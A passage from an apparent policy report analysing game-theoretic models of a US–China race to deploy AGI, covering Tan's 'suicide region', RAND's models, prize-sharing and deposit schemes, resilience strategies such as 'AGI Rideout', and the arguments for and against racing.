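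David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first published in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, making the catastrophe worse does nothing to discourage countries from deploying AGI. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 50 to the first country and nothing to the second, deploying it costs 1, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100.

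- If a country deploys first, it expects 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 − 1, or −26.
- If its rival deploys first, it expects −0.5 × 100, or −50.

Each country would rather lose 26 than 50, so it tries to deploy first, even though both would be better off if nobody did. If the harm from the catastrophe were 200, the expected losses would be 76 and 100. Deploying first would still be better by 24, because the extra harm adds equally to both losses. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss. In this example, the region covers any AGI worth between 2 and 102. The upper limit would rise to 202 if the harm were 200.

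The two models differ because RAND's countries can avoid the added risk if both are careful, whereas Tan assumes that if one country waits, its rival will deploy anyway. Tan explains that RAND models the choice before a race starts, while the suicide region describes a race already under way. Once the rival has accelerated in RAND's model, the shared risk doesn't affect the choice there either, and accelerating is always better.

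The result in Tan's example depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that if one country waits, its rival may also decide not to deploy, and that neither gains or loses anything if both hold back. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100, waiting is better as long as the chance of the rival deploying is below 52%. For a loss of 200, that threshold rises to 76%. A worse catastrophe therefore encourages restraint unless the rival is certain to deploy.

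Wanting AGI to be safe can make the race worse if each country trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. If each thinks its own has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, the advantage of deploying first rises from 24 to 34, or to 44 if the catastrophe is a loss of 200. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have justified competing by saying they would develop AI more responsibly than their rivals.

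Both models treat the two countries as identical. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports that an expert panel warned against viewing the competition as a simple or symmetric race. The United States has far more compute, for example, while China puts more emphasis on adoption. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if the countries had different payoffs, or if the second country to develop AGI could benefit from the first one's work.

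### Changing the incentives

In Tan's example, sharing the prize would remove the reason to deploy first only if the second country received at least 48% of it. The share has to be that large because waiting doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. A winner might break its promise to share, and a decisive advantage would make that promise hard to enforce.

Tan also considers making developers put up a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make developers as cautious as is best for both countries together, the deposit would have to be twice the damage a catastrophe would do to one country. Nobody could put up that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit might still discourage some unsafe launches.

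Monitoring could calm the race while both countries were far from AGI, because each could see that it had time for safety work. Closer to AGI, monitoring might intensify the race, because a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a way to share the prize.

### Making second place survivable

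Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND in April 2026, suggest a strategy called "AGI Rideout", in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then have less to gain by attacking or by reaching AGI first, and the United States would have more options if it came second. The strategy doesn't require winning the race or slowing it down. Frelinger and Mueller took inspiration from developments that made the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers more stable.

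In RAND's example, Rideout would raise the value of second place for the United States. If the shared cost were 5 and second place were worth more than 75, the United States would no longer have a reason to accelerate against a careful rival. It could start raising that value without an agreement with China or any trust in it. But China's choice would still depend on its own payoffs, so American defences would also have to reduce what China could gain by being first.

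Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, gather better intelligence on rivals and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. Many of the same defences would help against terrorism and AI accidents, which Mazarr thinks are more likely than one country suddenly disarming another. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge over time.

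Rideout and MAIM conflict, because China can no longer threaten to sabotage any data centre that the United States protects. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence might see these defences as preparations for a race.

Rideout works best if an AGI leader's advantage is limited or temporary. Backup power stations, secure networks and spare data centres could help a country survive being a few months behind. They might do little against a superintelligence that could defeat every defence, which is the scenario that advocates of racing fear most.

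### The case for racing anyway

The case for racing is strongest if the rival will build AGI as fast as it can whatever anyone else does. In that case, most of the dangers of a race already exist, and holding back mainly makes the rival more likely to win. If the winner could dominate the world permanently, the loser could not catch up later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race in that situation, because they don't think any rival is certain to race.

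People who trust a democracy more than a dictatorship with that much power have a further reason to want the democracy to win. A country that is well ahead can also take time for safety checks and still keep some of its lead. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and each year of delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may also need very advanced models, either to study or to do some of the research.

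But racing would leave less time for that research. If AI progressed twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each model before a more capable one replaced it. Faster progress in AI also does little to speed up laws and treaties.

This case is weakest in its certainty about what the rival will do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dated October 2026, finds that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. The United States could therefore wait for clearer evidence before committing to a race, but waiting is risky if China could hide a large project. Predd and colleagues gave participants in their crisis exercise up to 12 months' warning, but real officials might get less.

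Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing only when the desire to reach AGI first mainly drives its decisions about developing AI. By that definition, the United States could stay ahead without racing if it kept buying chips, funding research and improving security but didn't abandon safety checks to gain a few weeks. Because it already has far more compute than China, racing might improve its chance of being first by less than it would if the two were evenly matched, and could push China into a race it has not yet joined.
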